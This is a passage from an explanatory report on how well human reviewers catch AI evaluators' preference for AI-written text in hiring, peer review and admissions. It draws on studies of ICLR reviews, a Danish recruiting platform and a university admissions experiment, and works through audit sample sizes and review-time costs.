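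In the third case, 66.2% of those who judged first were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the AI's wrong answer. Much of this benefit disappeared when the people who judged first then saw the AI's answer and could confirm or change their own. At that point 43.2% were right, compared with 34.2% of the other group at the same step, and the difference was not statistically significant.

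Only 25 of the 150 people adopted the AI's wrong answer outright, and many others chose a "medium" probability of guilt. If reviewers react to a skewed ranking the same way, they might move a wrongly rejected applicant up a few places without putting them on the shortlist.

In the two cases where the AI was right, however, people who judged first did worse. Only 35.1% of them got both cases right, compared with 63.2% of those who saw the AI's answer first. Agudo and colleagues then ran a larger experiment in which 260 people judged nine cases, rating guilt on a scale from 0 to 100. When the evidence suggested innocence but the AI suggested guilt, those who judged first gave an average rating of 18, compared with 28 for those who had seen the AI's answer.

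These results suggest that a deployer should record and keep the reviewer's first decision, not treat it as practice. If it conflicts with the evaluator's verdict, a second person who has seen neither could decide. Auditors could also use the recorded decisions as independent reference judgements. However, having the reviewer decide first does not correct for tastes the reviewer and evaluator share.

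*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) points out that people who judge alone get no help. It proposes giving the model the narrower task of matching statements with the same meaning across many responses, while people remain responsible for the judgement. In hiring, a recruiter could list the required experience and have a model find where each résumé mentions it. This should reduce the effect of writing style on the result, although Pombal and colleagues found self-preference even when models only checked work against yes-or-no criteria.

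### What one session misses

Wilson and colleagues' participants completed four rounds, and Gaudeul and colleagues' professionals judged 12 pairs, but a recruiter may use the same screening tool for months. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using a system.

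They separate several effects that a short experiment can't distinguish. Suppose that, six months after a firm introduces a screening tool, recruiters who have never used it make the right decision 70% of the time. Recruiters who receive its advice for the first time that day are right 78% of the time, and those who have used it throughout are right 68% of the time. The *immediate effect* is a gain of 8 points, and the *habituation effect*, the change from repeated use, is a loss of 10. Together they give the total effect:

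Total effect (−2) = immediate effect (+8) + habituation effect (−10)

Using the tool may also have a *skilling effect*, which remains when the tool is taken away. If recruiters who had used it for six months were right 65% of the time without it, compared with 70% for recruiters who had never used it, the skilling effect would be a loss of 5 percentage points. An experiment that lasted an afternoon would detect the gain from using the tool but not this loss.

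Early mistakes can make people sceptical of a system, while a long run of reasonable recommendations may make them less attentive over time. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites evidence of recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel" when they had better AI. When an evaluator favours its own output, people seem more likely to grow reliant than sceptical, because they rarely discover the resulting mistakes.

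Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring these effects with a staggered trial, in which some people always receive advice, some never do, and others start or stop receiving it at different times. Showing advice on randomly chosen cases instead can give misleading results, because advice on earlier cases may affect how people handle later ones without it. The staggered design assumes that the algorithm stays the same, so an employer would need the vendor not to update the model during the trial.

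### The experiment that would settle it

An experiment on self-preference could start with Xu and colleagues' résumés, which already have summaries by people and by several models. Working recruiters would choose between two candidates for the same job, one with a human-written summary and one with a model-written summary. Which candidate had the model-written summary would vary between recruiters, to balance out differences between the candidates. A separate panel, which did not know who wrote each summary, would judge which candidate was stronger.

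Some recruiters would see no recommendations, so their choices would show their own preferences. Others would see the evaluator's real recommendations, including its self-preference. A third group would see recommendations that were wrong just as often but favoured no author. If recruiters corrected fewer mistakes in the real recommendations than in the third group's, self-preference would be harder to catch than ordinary error.

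Half of the model-written summaries should come from a second model, following the logic of Roytburg and colleagues' baseline. In pairs where the panel preferred the candidate with the human-written summary, the researchers could then calculate:

Remaining self-preference = P(recruiter picks candidate with evaluator's text) − P(recruiter picks candidate with second model's text)

Suppose the evaluator wrongly recommends its own text in 70% of these pairs and the second model's in 55%, a difference of 15 points. If recruiters then wrongly chose those texts in 50% and 41% of pairs, human review would have removed 6 of the 15 points. The choices of recruiters who saw no recommendations would show whether the other 9 points came from the advice or from the recruiters' own taste.

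The researchers could also tell some recruiters who or what wrote each summary. If this removed the remaining self-preference, the main obstacle to correcting it would be that authorship is normally hidden. Otherwise, an authorship record would not help individual reviewers much, although auditors would still need one. Recruiters should also be able to flag recommendations they think are skewed and explain why.

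To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in remaining self-preference between two groups of recruiters, such an experiment would need about 12,500 decisions on pairs where the panel preferred the candidate with the human-written summary. It would need more if each recruiter's decisions tended to resemble one another. With as many decisions as Wilson and colleagues analysed, it could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more.

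## Observations of human review in peer review, recruiting and admissions

People followed biased recommendations closely in some experiments and loosely in others, but most of these experiments used invented cases. Studies of professionals at work can show what happens to real decisions, though researchers can seldom control what each reviewer sees. Peer review offers the most data, because some conferences publish their reviews and scores, and both authors and reviewers now use language models. The evidence from peer review seems to conflict, since models favoured model-written papers in a simulation, but a study of real reviews found little sign that reviewers who use AI do the same.

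### A simulated conference

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated a machine-learning conference. They took 100 papers that people had submitted to ICLR, one of the field's main conferences, and had DeepSeek models write papers from the same keywords. The models predicted their experimental results, because real experiments would have cost too much. To keep this from giving the models an advantage, the researchers capped each predicted improvement at the size reported in the matching human paper. Another model then played three reviewers, the authors who replied to them, and the *area chair*, the senior researcher who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. Papers with an average score of at least 6 out of 10 counted as accepted.

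A revised version of the study used three models from 2026 as reviewers. All three preferred the model-written papers.

| Reviewing model | Average score, human papers | Average score, model-written papers | Human papers accepted | Model-written papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47% | 71% |

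The score differences are small, but many papers were close to the cut-off, so Gemini's preference of 0.14 points coincided with a rise in acceptances from 47% to 71%. DeepSeek models wrote the papers, yet GPT-5.5 favoured them about twice as much as DeepSeek's own newer model did. This looks more like a general preference for model-written papers than self-preference.

Li and colleagues then asked 13 annotators with graduate-level training in computer science to compare 15 of the pairs without knowing who had written each paper. Two annotators read each pair. They preferred the human paper in 17 of the 30 judgements (56.7%) and the model-written one in 10 (33.3%), and called the other three ties. If readers had no preference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about a quarter of the time.

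The researchers had also picked the 15 pairs in which the model-written paper had the largest lead, about 0.8 points on average. Any judge that makes random errors tends to overrate the winner in its most lopsided verdicts, so people would probably disagree with it there even if it had no bias about authorship. Agreement could be quite different in the other pairs. Even in the 15 chosen pairs, a blind second reader would have agreed with the model a third of the time.

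Two further results show how hard it would be to explain a score. When a model polished 40% of the text of human papers without changing the reported results, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, just below the cut-off. All three reviewing models also scored papers about failures, risks or limitations 0.3 to 0.5 points below papers that proposed new methods, although ICLR's human reviewers had scored both kinds the same. If a plainly written study of a chatbot's biases received a low score, an area chair could not tell whether the writing or the subject had lowered it.

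### Reviews at real conferences

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, studied more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three large machine-learning conferences, ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They classed a text as AI-assisted if its word frequencies suggested that a model had produced more than 15% of it. By this standard, about 3% of papers and 27% of reviews at ICLR 2025 were AI-assisted. A person still submitted each of these reviews and was responsible for its score.

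The main analysis covers ICLR in 2024 and 2025, because ICLR also publishes the reviews of rejected papers. These are the average ratings on its ten-point scale:

| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

Reviewers who used AI gave higher scores to both kinds of paper, but the increase was 0.38 points larger for AI-assisted papers. Some research areas might have both more AI use and higher scores, so Sharma and colleagues fitted a regression that allows for this:

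Rating = β₀ + β₁ × (AI paper) + β₂ × (AI review) + β₃ × (AI paper × AI review) + effect of research area + error

Each bracket is 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't. Reviewers who wrote unaided rated AI-assisted papers 0.96 lower than human-written ones (β₁ = −0.96). An AI-assisted review increased a human-written paper's rating by 0.25 (β₂) and an AI-assisted paper's rating by β₂ + β₃, so β₃ is the extra increase for AI-assisted papers. It was 0.376, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.53.

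This looks like favouritism, but the regression compares ratings of different papers. If AI-assisted reviews happened to go to the better AI-assisted papers, β₃ would be positive even if nobody favoured anything. The researchers therefore turned to the 10,945 papers that had at least one review of each kind and calculated for each one:

Difference = average rating from AI-assisted reviews − average rating from human reviews

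Both sets of reviewers read the same papers, so topic, quality and style cannot explain the gap between their scores. The gap averaged 0.340 points for AI-assisted papers and 0.244 for human-written ones. The extra leniency towards AI-assisted papers was therefore 0.096 points, down from 0.376 in the regression, and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.058). The estimate is imprecise because only 405 of the papers were AI-assisted. A rough 95% interval calculated from the p-value runs from −0.02 to 0.22, which excludes the regression's estimate but not a preference half that size.

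For human-written papers, the two methods gave almost the same result. Nearly all of the difference came from AI-assisted papers, where the benefit of an AI-assisted review fell from 0.63 points to 0.34. The AI-assisted papers that received AI-assisted reviews may have been better than the others, or the 405 papers with both kinds of review may have been unusual.

Sharma and colleagues attribute the apparent favouritism to leniency towards all weak papers. To test this, they set aside one human review of each paper to measure its quality and compared the remaining reviews. Among papers rated 3 or lower in the set-aside review, scores from AI-assisted reviews were 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than those from human reviews, and the gap almost disappeared for better papers. About 52% of the AI-assisted papers were in the low-rated group, compared with 28% of the human-written ones. Leniency of 0.45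 points towards an extra 24% of papers would raise the average by about 0.11 points, enough to account for the remaining 0.096. The reasoning resembles that of the evaluator quality baseline because it distinguishes leniency towards all weak work from favouritism towards AI-assisted work in particular.

Other results fit this explanation less well. The paper describes its findings for NeurIPS and ICML as null, but its appendix reports that AI-assisted reviews at NeurIPS 2025 gave AI-assisted papers an extra 0.18 points on a six-point scale, which is statistically significant. Leniency towards weak papers is unlikely to be the cause, because nearly all the papers in the NeurIPS data had been accepted, and AI-assisted reviews scored human-written papers no higher than human reviews did. When the researchers compared reviews of the same NeurIPS paper, the estimate was 0.15 and no longer significant,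 but only 66 of those papers were AI-assisted. The regression estimate was positive in every year of every conference studied, so a small preference remains possible.

The researchers also found no significant extra leniency when they looked only at accepted ICLR papers, but that comparison is hard to interpret. Acceptance depends heavily on the scores, so excluding rejected papers removes most low ratings and much of the variation that could reveal a preference.

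### Detection errors and self-selected reviewers

The study can detect AI use only through word frequencies. The researchers took their reference frequencies from abstracts of computer science papers and from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and applied them to full papers and to reviews, which are a different kind of writing. So few papers were flagged that if the method wrongly flagged 1% of human-written papers, about a third of the flagged papers would be human-written. The method would also miss AI-assisted papers whose authors used other models or edited the output heavily.

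Like readers' mistakes about authorship, these errors make a real preference look smaller, and here mistakes about papers and reviews compound each other:

Measured extra kindness = true extra kindness × (p₁ − p₀) × (r₁ − r₀)

Here p₁ is the share of flagged papers that are AI-assisted, p₀ is the share of unflagged papers that are, and r₁ and r₀ are the same shares for reviews. If p₁ is 67%, p₀ is 10%, r₁ is 80% and r₀ is 15%, the measured preference would be 37% of the true one, so a true preference of 0.26 points would appear as 0.096. These shares are invented for illustration, but they are not extreme, so the study's result is better evidence against a large preference than against a moderate one.

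Comparing reviews of the same paper also does not control for differences between reviewers. Those who chose to use AI may have been busier, less experienced or more generous to begin with, and so would have given higher scores anyway. They may also have used AI mainly for certain papers, such as those outside their specialty. To separate the effect of AI from differences between reviewers, a conference would have to randomly allow or forbid AI for each review.

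The published scores are also the final ones. Reviewers could change their original scores after reading the authors' replies and one another's reviews, though Sharma and colleagues cite evidence that 75% to 81% of reviews stayed the same. Discussion tends to bring scores closer together, so it would probably hide part of any preference in the original reviews.

### What the person added

The researchers also had GPT-4o write complete reviews of 540 ICLR 2025 papers on its own. Its ratings stayed almost entirely between 6 and 7, whatever the paper's quality. (The ICLR scale has no 7, so these are presumably averages.) Such reviews would give a conference almost no help in deciding which papers to accept. Human reviewers who used AI were also more generous to weak papers than other reviewers were, but their scores still rose clearly with quality.

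GPT-4o's ratings exceeded those of human reviewers by 1.62 points for human-written papers and by 2.25 for AI-assisted ones. Sharma and colleagues note that this difference of 0.625 points is about 85% smaller among real reviewers who used AI. GPT-4o's larger difference could arise without favouritism, because nearly constant scores would also produce one. A reviewer who gave every ICLR paper 6.5, regardless of authorship, would exceed the average human rating by 1.4 points for human-written papers and by 2.35 for AI-assisted ones, a gap of almost a full point.

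The fall in general leniency is more informative. GPT-4o alone was about 1.6 points too generous to human-written papers by human standards, while people using AI were only about 0.25 points more generous than their colleagues. The data cannot show whether these people corrected most of the model's error, which would be human oversight of an evaluator model. Many of them may have decided on a score first and used a chatbot only to write it up, in which case there was no model verdict to correct.

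Newer models seem to distinguish accepted papers from rejected ones better than GPT-4o did. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 review 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. A third had been rejected, a third accepted for poster sessions and a third chosen for talks, the most selective category. All three models gave accepted papers a higher median score than rejected ones (6 versus 4 for GPT-5.4 and Claude, and 8 versus 6 for Gemini).

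None of the three models distinguished papers chosen for talks from those accepted as posters, although human ratings did, with medians of 6.5 for talks and 5.33 for posters. The comparison favours people, since their ratings helped determine which papers became talks. Still, the finding suggests that human judgement adds most in choosing among good papers, where a current model would help little and its small preference for a particular writing style could decide the outcome. A conference could probably use a model to identify many of the weaker papers.

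Area chairs are the next safeguard because they can discount a review that seems too kind, but they also use AI. The detection method flagged 49% of their written decisions at ICLR 2025. Among papers with similar scores, those with an AI-assisted decision had about 24% higher odds of acceptance. Chairs may have used AI more often to write acceptances, which mostly require a summary, and written the more delicate rejections themselves. The higher odds don't show that AI led chairs to accept more papers. When Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o the reviews of 230 papers and asked it to decide, it accepted 19%, while the chairs had accepted 47%.

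Area chairs probably differ in whether they correct a skewed review. Arous, Kennard and colleagues (2026), in *Hands-Off or Hands-On?*, interviewed 27 ICLR area chairs in 2023. Some took an active part in discussions and argued for papers they thought promising, while others acted more like judges and deferred to the reviewers' consensus. If several reviewers had used similar models, their reviews could share the same bias, and a chair who deferred to their consensus would pass it on.

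### Conference rules on AI reviewing

ICML adopted a rule for 2026 that could affect these biases. Authors and reviewers had to declare whether they accepted a conservative or a permissive policy on AI use, and the organisers matched papers with reviewers accordingly. Authors can therefore refuse to have a chatbot read their unpublished work, but the matching also sends more of the AI-assisted papers to reviewers who are allowed to use AI.

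Sharma and colleagues objected to the rule in January 2026. They argued that these reviewers' general leniency would let in more weak AI-assisted papers, not that they would favour AI-written text as such. They estimated that the effect on scores would be modest. If matching raised the share of AI-assisted reviews from 27% to 60% for papers under the permissive policy, and each such review scored papers 0.3 points higher, average scores would rise by about 0.1 points. The simulated conference showed that a shift of that size can matter for papers near the cut-off.

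Matching would also make a preference harder to detect. The best evidence so far comes from papers with both AI-assisted and human reviews, but papers under the conservative policy should have only human ones. Organisers could preserve the comparison by assigning one reviewer from the other group to a random sample of papers, with the authors' consent for papers under the conservative policy.

In a pilot programme, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which runs another large conference, gave authors a separate AI review alongside the human ones and gave decision-makers AI summaries of the discussions. A separate, labelled AI review makes oversight easier because anyone can compare its score with the human scores and check whether it favours certain papers, which is impossible once a reviewer has blended a chatbot's opinion into their own text.

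### Recruiters and a list of recommended candidates

Peer-review data seldom show what a model recommended before the person decided. The Danish recruiting platform Jobindex has such records, and *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* uses them to study gender bias. Jobindex's recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, a model has compared CVs with the job advertisement and first shown recruiters a list of 100 candidates. They can use the list and then search for more people, or skip it and search by hand. The researchers, one of whom works for Jobindex, analysed 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025.

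They measured gender balance by dividing women's selection rate by men's. This is a form of *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. A ratio of 0.7 means a woman in the database was 70% as likely to be selected as a man.

| Candidates | Impact ratio |
|---|---|
| Top of the AI's list, where recruiters used it | 0.71 |
| People contacted from the AI's list | 0.79 |
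| People found by hand after seeing the list | 0.88 |
| Everyone contacted, where recruiters used the list | 0.85 |
| People found by hand, where recruiters skipped the list | 0.81 |

The first two rows give the clearest evidence that human review changed the outcome, since they cover the same jobs and lists. If recruiters had simply contacted the AI's top candidates, the ratio would have been 0.71. Their own choices from the list raised it to 0.79.

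Recruiters did this without seeing candidates' names, photographs or gender. The researchers suspect that the model had learned its bias from earlier decisions, when recruiters could still see names and photographs. People who judged the CVs on other grounds then partly undid the bias without having to notice it. The same could happen with self-preference if recruiters focused on work history and were indifferent to the prose that the model scored highly.

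The researchers also conclude that people and AI together produce fairer results than people alone, because the ratio was 0.85 when recruiters used the list and 0.81 when they did not. That comparison is much weaker because recruiters decided for themselves when to use the list, often according to the industry or how difficult the job seemed, and some kinds of work attract far more men than others.

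The AI's own lists suggest that the two sets of jobs differed. Its top candidates had an average ratio of 0.70 across all jobs and 0.71 where recruiters used the list, which implies about 0.68 where they skipped it. This 0.03 difference existed before any recruiter made a choice, and it is most of the 0.04 improvement that the researchers credit to the combination. For the AI's full lists of 100, the same calculation gives a difference of about 0.05, which is more than the apparent benefit. The mix of jobs could therefore explain why the combination looked better.

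An impact ratio also measures only balance, not whether recruiters chose the right people. The ratios in the table compare each group with everyone in the database, including people unqualified for the job. Candidates' replies are only a partial check on quality, because Jobindex does not know who was hired. Jobs with a more balanced set of candidates had slightly more positive replies, so the greater balance apparently did not make the matches less suitable.

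Unlike many human reviewers, the recruiters could search the whole database and find people the model had left out. The candidates they found this way after using the list were the most balanced group of all. The researchers could also measure the bias afterwards, because many candidates had stated their gender and first names reliably indicated it for most of the others, whereas authorship would have been much harder to infer.

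### Admissions officers and an arbitrary score

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) controlled the scores shown to admissions officers at their selective US university, whereas the Jobindex researchers could not control what recruiters saw. The team built two models to predict whether an applicant would be admitted. Both used the same method and the same kinds of information, including grades, essays and activities, but one learned from a single year of past decisions and the other from two. They were about equally accurate overall, yet they gave different scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, to 73% of the 19,545 applicants in the 2022 admissions round.

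For each applicant, the researchers chose at random which model's score the officers would see. Neither score was known to be worse, so the experiment did not deliberately mislead anyone, but about half of the applicants whose scores differed got the less favourable one by chance. Lee and colleagues call the effect of this accident *algorithmic sensitivity*:

Algorithmic sensitivity = P(admitted | higher score shown) − P(admitted | lower score shown)

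Among the 14,305 applicants whose two scores differed, the effect of the difference was 0.42 percentage points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.21). The effect would be well above zero if officers followed the scores closely. Larger gaps between the scores did not have consistently larger effects. When the models differed by three, four or five points, some estimates were significant but had opposite signs.

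The result is less reassuring than it appears because the university admitted so few people. About 3.95% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score and 4.37% when they saw the higher one. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, so seeing the higher score could have raised an applicant's chances by as much as a quarter. Nearly half of the score differences were only one point, which officers might reasonably have ignored. Still, the experiment rules out anything close to the deference that Wilson and colleagues observed in their online participants.

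The university presented the scores as a rough guide to which files deserved early attention, a different role from that of a typical hiring recommendation. It never accepted or rejected anyone on a score alone. Officers also read recommendation letters, which the models had not seen. Lee and colleagues cannot tell whether officers paid little attention to the scores or used them while allowing for their imprecision. They caution that the result does not show officers performing the kind of oversight that policies assume.

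Admissions officers who resist arbitrary score differences will not necessarily resist an AI evaluator's self-preference. The two scores differed because of the years of data used for training, so nothing in an applicant's file gave an officer a reason to agree with the higher one. But an officer might also prefer the polished, model-written essays that an evaluator favours.

In other field studies that Lee and colleagues review, professionals sometimes reduced a system's bias and sometimes increased it. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and White children were referred for child welfare investigation. The workers who screened the calls narrowed it to 9%. In Kentucky, judges who overrode recommended bail terms were more likely to set harsher ones when the defendant was Black. In Virginia, judges were lenient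 towards young defendants despite their high risk scores, and used the scores less over time. Whether professional discretion corrects a bias therefore depends on what the professionals themselves prefer.

### One law firm's experience

Some employers also believe they have seen AI favour AI-written applications. In the column *What if the HR department's AI prefers resumes written by AI?*, Financial Times writer Clark (2026) warns that such a bias would add a new danger to an already dismal hiring arms race. The Irish Times' *What if AI prefers CVs written by AI?* (2026) says in its summary that the signs point to such a preference, and calls one law firm's experience revealing. One firm's account can alert other employers to a possible problem, but it cannot show how common the problem is or, without the controls of a full audit, whether self-preference is the cause.

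## Calculations of what human review can catch at scale

An employer that suspects its screening model of favouring certain applications can start by checking its own shortlists, but it will learn very little from a single list. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and the model shortlists 40. Half the applicants had the same model write part of their résumés, and the other half wrote unaided. The two groups are equally qualified, but the model is 60% more likely to shortlist someone from the first group, a figure at the top of the range in Xu and colleagues' simulation.

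If r is the chance that an applicant who wrote unaided is shortlisted, then 500 × 1.6r + 500 × r = 40. So r is about 3.1%, compared with 4.9% for applicants who used the model, and the shortlist holds about 15 people from the first group and 25 from the second. An unbiased model would have picked about 20 from each, so roughly five people lost their places because of how their résumés were written.

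### What one shortlist can show

Even if the employer knew who used the model, a split of 25 to 15 would be weak evidence of bias. If each place were equally likely to go to either group, the model's users would get 25 or more of the 40 places about 8% of the time. An employer with no prior reason to suspect a bias in that direction should also count lists equally lopsided the other way, which brings the figure to 15%. To pass the usual threshold for statistical significance, the list would need to include at least 27 of the model's users, and the biased model would produce such a list only 27% of the time.

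If the employer pooled four such shortlists from different vacancies, or about 145 places, it would have an 80% chance of detecting the bias. But this assumes an accurate authorship record. If the employer relied instead on readers who were as good at spotting AI text as the admissions officers in Isley and colleagues' study, it would need about 25 shortlists. It would also have to assume that the two groups were equally qualified, which it can't take for granted with real applicants.

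The 60% figure is uncertain. At 23%, the bottom of Xu and colleagues' range, the split would be about 22 to 18, and a fair process would give the model's users at least 22 places 32% of the time. However, their simulation picked four résumés out of ten, while the employer here picks one in 25, and a small advantage matters more when a smaller share is picked. If scores follow a bell curve, an advantage that makes someone 60% more likely to be in the top 40% makes them nearly three times as likely to be in the top 4%. The split would then be about 30 to 10, which would be strong evidence of bias even from one list.

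A reviewer who reads only the shortlist never sees the five people who lost their places, whatever the size of the bias. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) similarly points out that a fairness disparity calculated only from accepted people leaves out those who were rejected.

### How many matched pairs a test needs

Matched pairs are much more informative, because each comparison tests the preference directly. The number of pairs needed depends on the *power* of the test, which is the chance of detecting a bias of a given size if it exists. With 80% power, an auditor would miss such a bias one time in five. The significance level limits how often an auditor reports a preference that doesn't exist. At 5%, this would happen in about one in 20 tests of a screener with no preference.

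To tell a screener that picks its own text with probability p from one that picks it half the time, an auditor needs approximately

Pairs = ((0.98 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) ÷ (p − 0.5))²

The 0.98 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For a screener that picks its own text 60% of the time, the numerator is 0.98 + 0.84 × 0.49, or about 1.39. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring the result gives 194.

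| Screener picks its own text | Matched pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 55% of the time | about 780 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 83% | about 15 |
| 91% | about 9 |

The last two rows use the adjusted gaps of 67 and 82 points that Xu and colleagues found for GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o. An auditor could detect a bias that large with roughly ten pairs, although the formula is only approximate for such small tests. Halving the bias roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed.

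To check whether the cause is self-preference, the auditor also has to swap in a second model's text, which these numbers don't cover. If the screener wrongly picks its own version in 70% of cases and the second model's in 55%, the auditor needs about 160 résumés for which human reviewers preferred the person's version to both. If the rates are 70% and 65%, the number rises to about 1,370. Both figures assume that the screener's two verdicts on each résumé are unrelated. If the verdicts tend to agree, the auditor needs fewer résumés. Detecting a small preference specific to one model therefore takes much more human review than detecting a strong preference for model-written text in general.

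### Looking for the people who lost their places

Matched pairs can reveal a bias but cannot identify which applicants it affected. To find them, a reviewer has to search the 960 rejections, where the five affected applicants make up only about 0.5%. A random sample of 100 rejections has a 42% chance of including at least one of the five. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to read about 430.

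Lawyers face the same problem when they need to know what software missed in sorting documents for a court case. *Elusion* is the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes the field's "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which are enough to estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that samples of 385 or even 2,400 give only a coarse estimate of *recall*, the share of all relevant documents that the search found.

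The shortlist example shows why. Suppose that 35 of the 40 people on the list would be there without the bias. The other five places should have gone to people the model rejected, so its recall is 35 out of 40, or 87.5%. If a reviewer samples 385 of the 960 rejections, each wrongly rejected person in the sample stands for about 2.5 among all the rejections. The reviewer would estimate recall at 100% after finding none and at 78% after finding four, and either result could easily happen by chance.

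Checking only the items a model has flagged can be even more misleading. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026), a language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. Someone who checked only the postings labelled remote would have found very few mistakes, but the model had missed 55% of the remote jobs. The missed jobs also paid better than comparable ones it had found, so the errors distorted the estimated pay gap. Farahat recommends sampling both the postings labelled remote and the rest, and checking more where misses are likely. This takes a lot of reading, since one posting read from the larger group can represent 300 records.

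A reviewer could also use the screener to choose which rejections to read. Barach (2026) proposes a way to do this in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*. The method replaces details that reveal a characteristic such as sex or race with those of the favoured group, scores the person again and flags any decision that changes. In tests on public data, none of it from hiring, reviewing 5% of decisions chosen this way found 55% of the people harmed by the bias, compared with 6% when reviewers selected cases by group. The comparison favours the method, because Barach used the same re-scoring to define who had been harmed.

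The employer could adapt this to self-preference by having one model rewrite every applicant's summary, then ranking all 1,000 again and reading the files of rejected applicants who move into the top 40. This would not require an authorship record. But rewriting also helps people who write badly, and random variation in the scores would move some applicants, so a person would still have to judge each case.

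### The cost in hours

An average vacancy attracts fewer than 1,000 applicants, but some attract far more. *The application explosion* (Tyler, 2026) reports that UK employers surveyed by the Institute of Student Employers (ISE) receive an average of 140 applications per graduate vacancy, and 290 in retail, consumer goods and tourism. According to ISE's *Student Recruitment Survey 2025* (2025), the overall average was 38 in 2002/3 and 86 in 2022/3. The company in *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) received about 200 applications per opening. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) advertised one junior software engineering position and received 34,493 applications.

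The best figure for reading time comes from Lerner and Bergman's *Are recruiters better than a coin flip at judging resumes?*, in which 76 technical recruiters made nearly 2,200 judgements of engineers' résumés, with a bonus for accurate predictions. The median judgement took 31 seconds. The table shows the example at that pace and at an assumed five minutes for careful reading. The figures for the targeted sample are based on the untested assumption that Barach's 55% would carry over to hiring.

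| Task | Files to read | Hours at 31 seconds each | Hours at 5 minutes each | Wrongly rejected people among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlist only | 40 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Random sample of rejections | 100 | 0.9 | 8.3 | 0.5 on average |
| Larger random sample | 430 | 3.7 | 36 | 2.2 on average |
| Targeted sample of rejections | 48 | 0.4 | 4 | about 3 |
| Every application | 1,000 | 8.6 | 83 | 5 |
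| Test with 194 matched pairs, three reviewers | 1,164 | 10 | 97 | none |

The matched-pair test takes many hours because three people read both versions of every résumé, though they would save time where the versions are identical. However, the employer doesn't have to repeat it for every vacancy. An employer with 20 such vacancies a year would need about 1,670 hours to read every application carefully, but about 390 to run the test every three months. The employer would need more tests if the jobs differed or the vendor changed the model.

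Reading every application quickly would take less than nine hours, but quick judgements are poor. Lerner and Bergman's recruiters correctly predicted whether an engineer would pass a practice interview only 55% of the time. When two recruiters judged the same résumé, they agreed on whether to interview the person 64% of the time. They would have agreed about 53% of the time by chance, because they said yes to 62% of candidates overall. Recruiters who took longer than 45 seconds tended to be more accurate, though this was only a correlation.

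This disagreement makes a sample of rejections hard to interpret. A reviewer who would interview 62% of applicants would object to hundreds of the 960 rejections because the employer has only 40 places. The reviewer has to read both files to decide whether a rejected applicant is better than someone on the shortlist. Even then, one recruiter's disagreement with the model may only reflect the usual disagreement between recruiters.

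### What happens when reviewers are short of time

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the limit on review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs to review, L the time each one needs and C the time available. If recruiters have ten hours for 1,000 applications, they can spend an average of 36 seconds on each, even if the employer's policy requires careful review. The paper cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners whose promotions left them less time per application searched less and granted more patents, which were less likely to be valid. Leaving a model's ranking unchanged is probably the recruiter's equivalent of granting a weak patent.

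Averages can hide this shortage. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) simulated what share of transactions a fraud team would have to review by hand. On one dataset, the average was 46%, but in the busiest periods it was 100%. Recruitment has busy periods too, and the Danish recruiters in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* were told to spend less time per job when work piled up. On average, they looked at about 106 candidates' search results and opened about 24 CVs per job, so with 1,000 applicants they would have left most files unread.

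Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, show mathematically that cutting back can be a rational response. Time spent checking one output delays everything behind it in the queue. As the queue grows, a reviewer who wants to minimise total delay checks only the riskier outputs and spends less time on those. In their model, the chance that an error survives r hours of review is

p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−κr)

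Here p₀ is the chance with no review, κ is the reviewer's skill, and p∞ is the chance that remains no matter how long the review lasts. For self-preference, p∞ is probably high, because a reviewer who spends another ten minutes on a résumé still won't learn which model wrote the summary.

ProPublica obtained internal documents from Cigna, a US health insurer that used software to flag claims when a test did not match the diagnosis. Over two months in 2022, the company's doctors signed off on more than 300,000 denials, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours, whereas five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours. Cigna denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. The software used a list of rules rather than a language model, but it left the doctors in the same position as a recruiter who approves rejections in bulk.

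### When mistakes are rare

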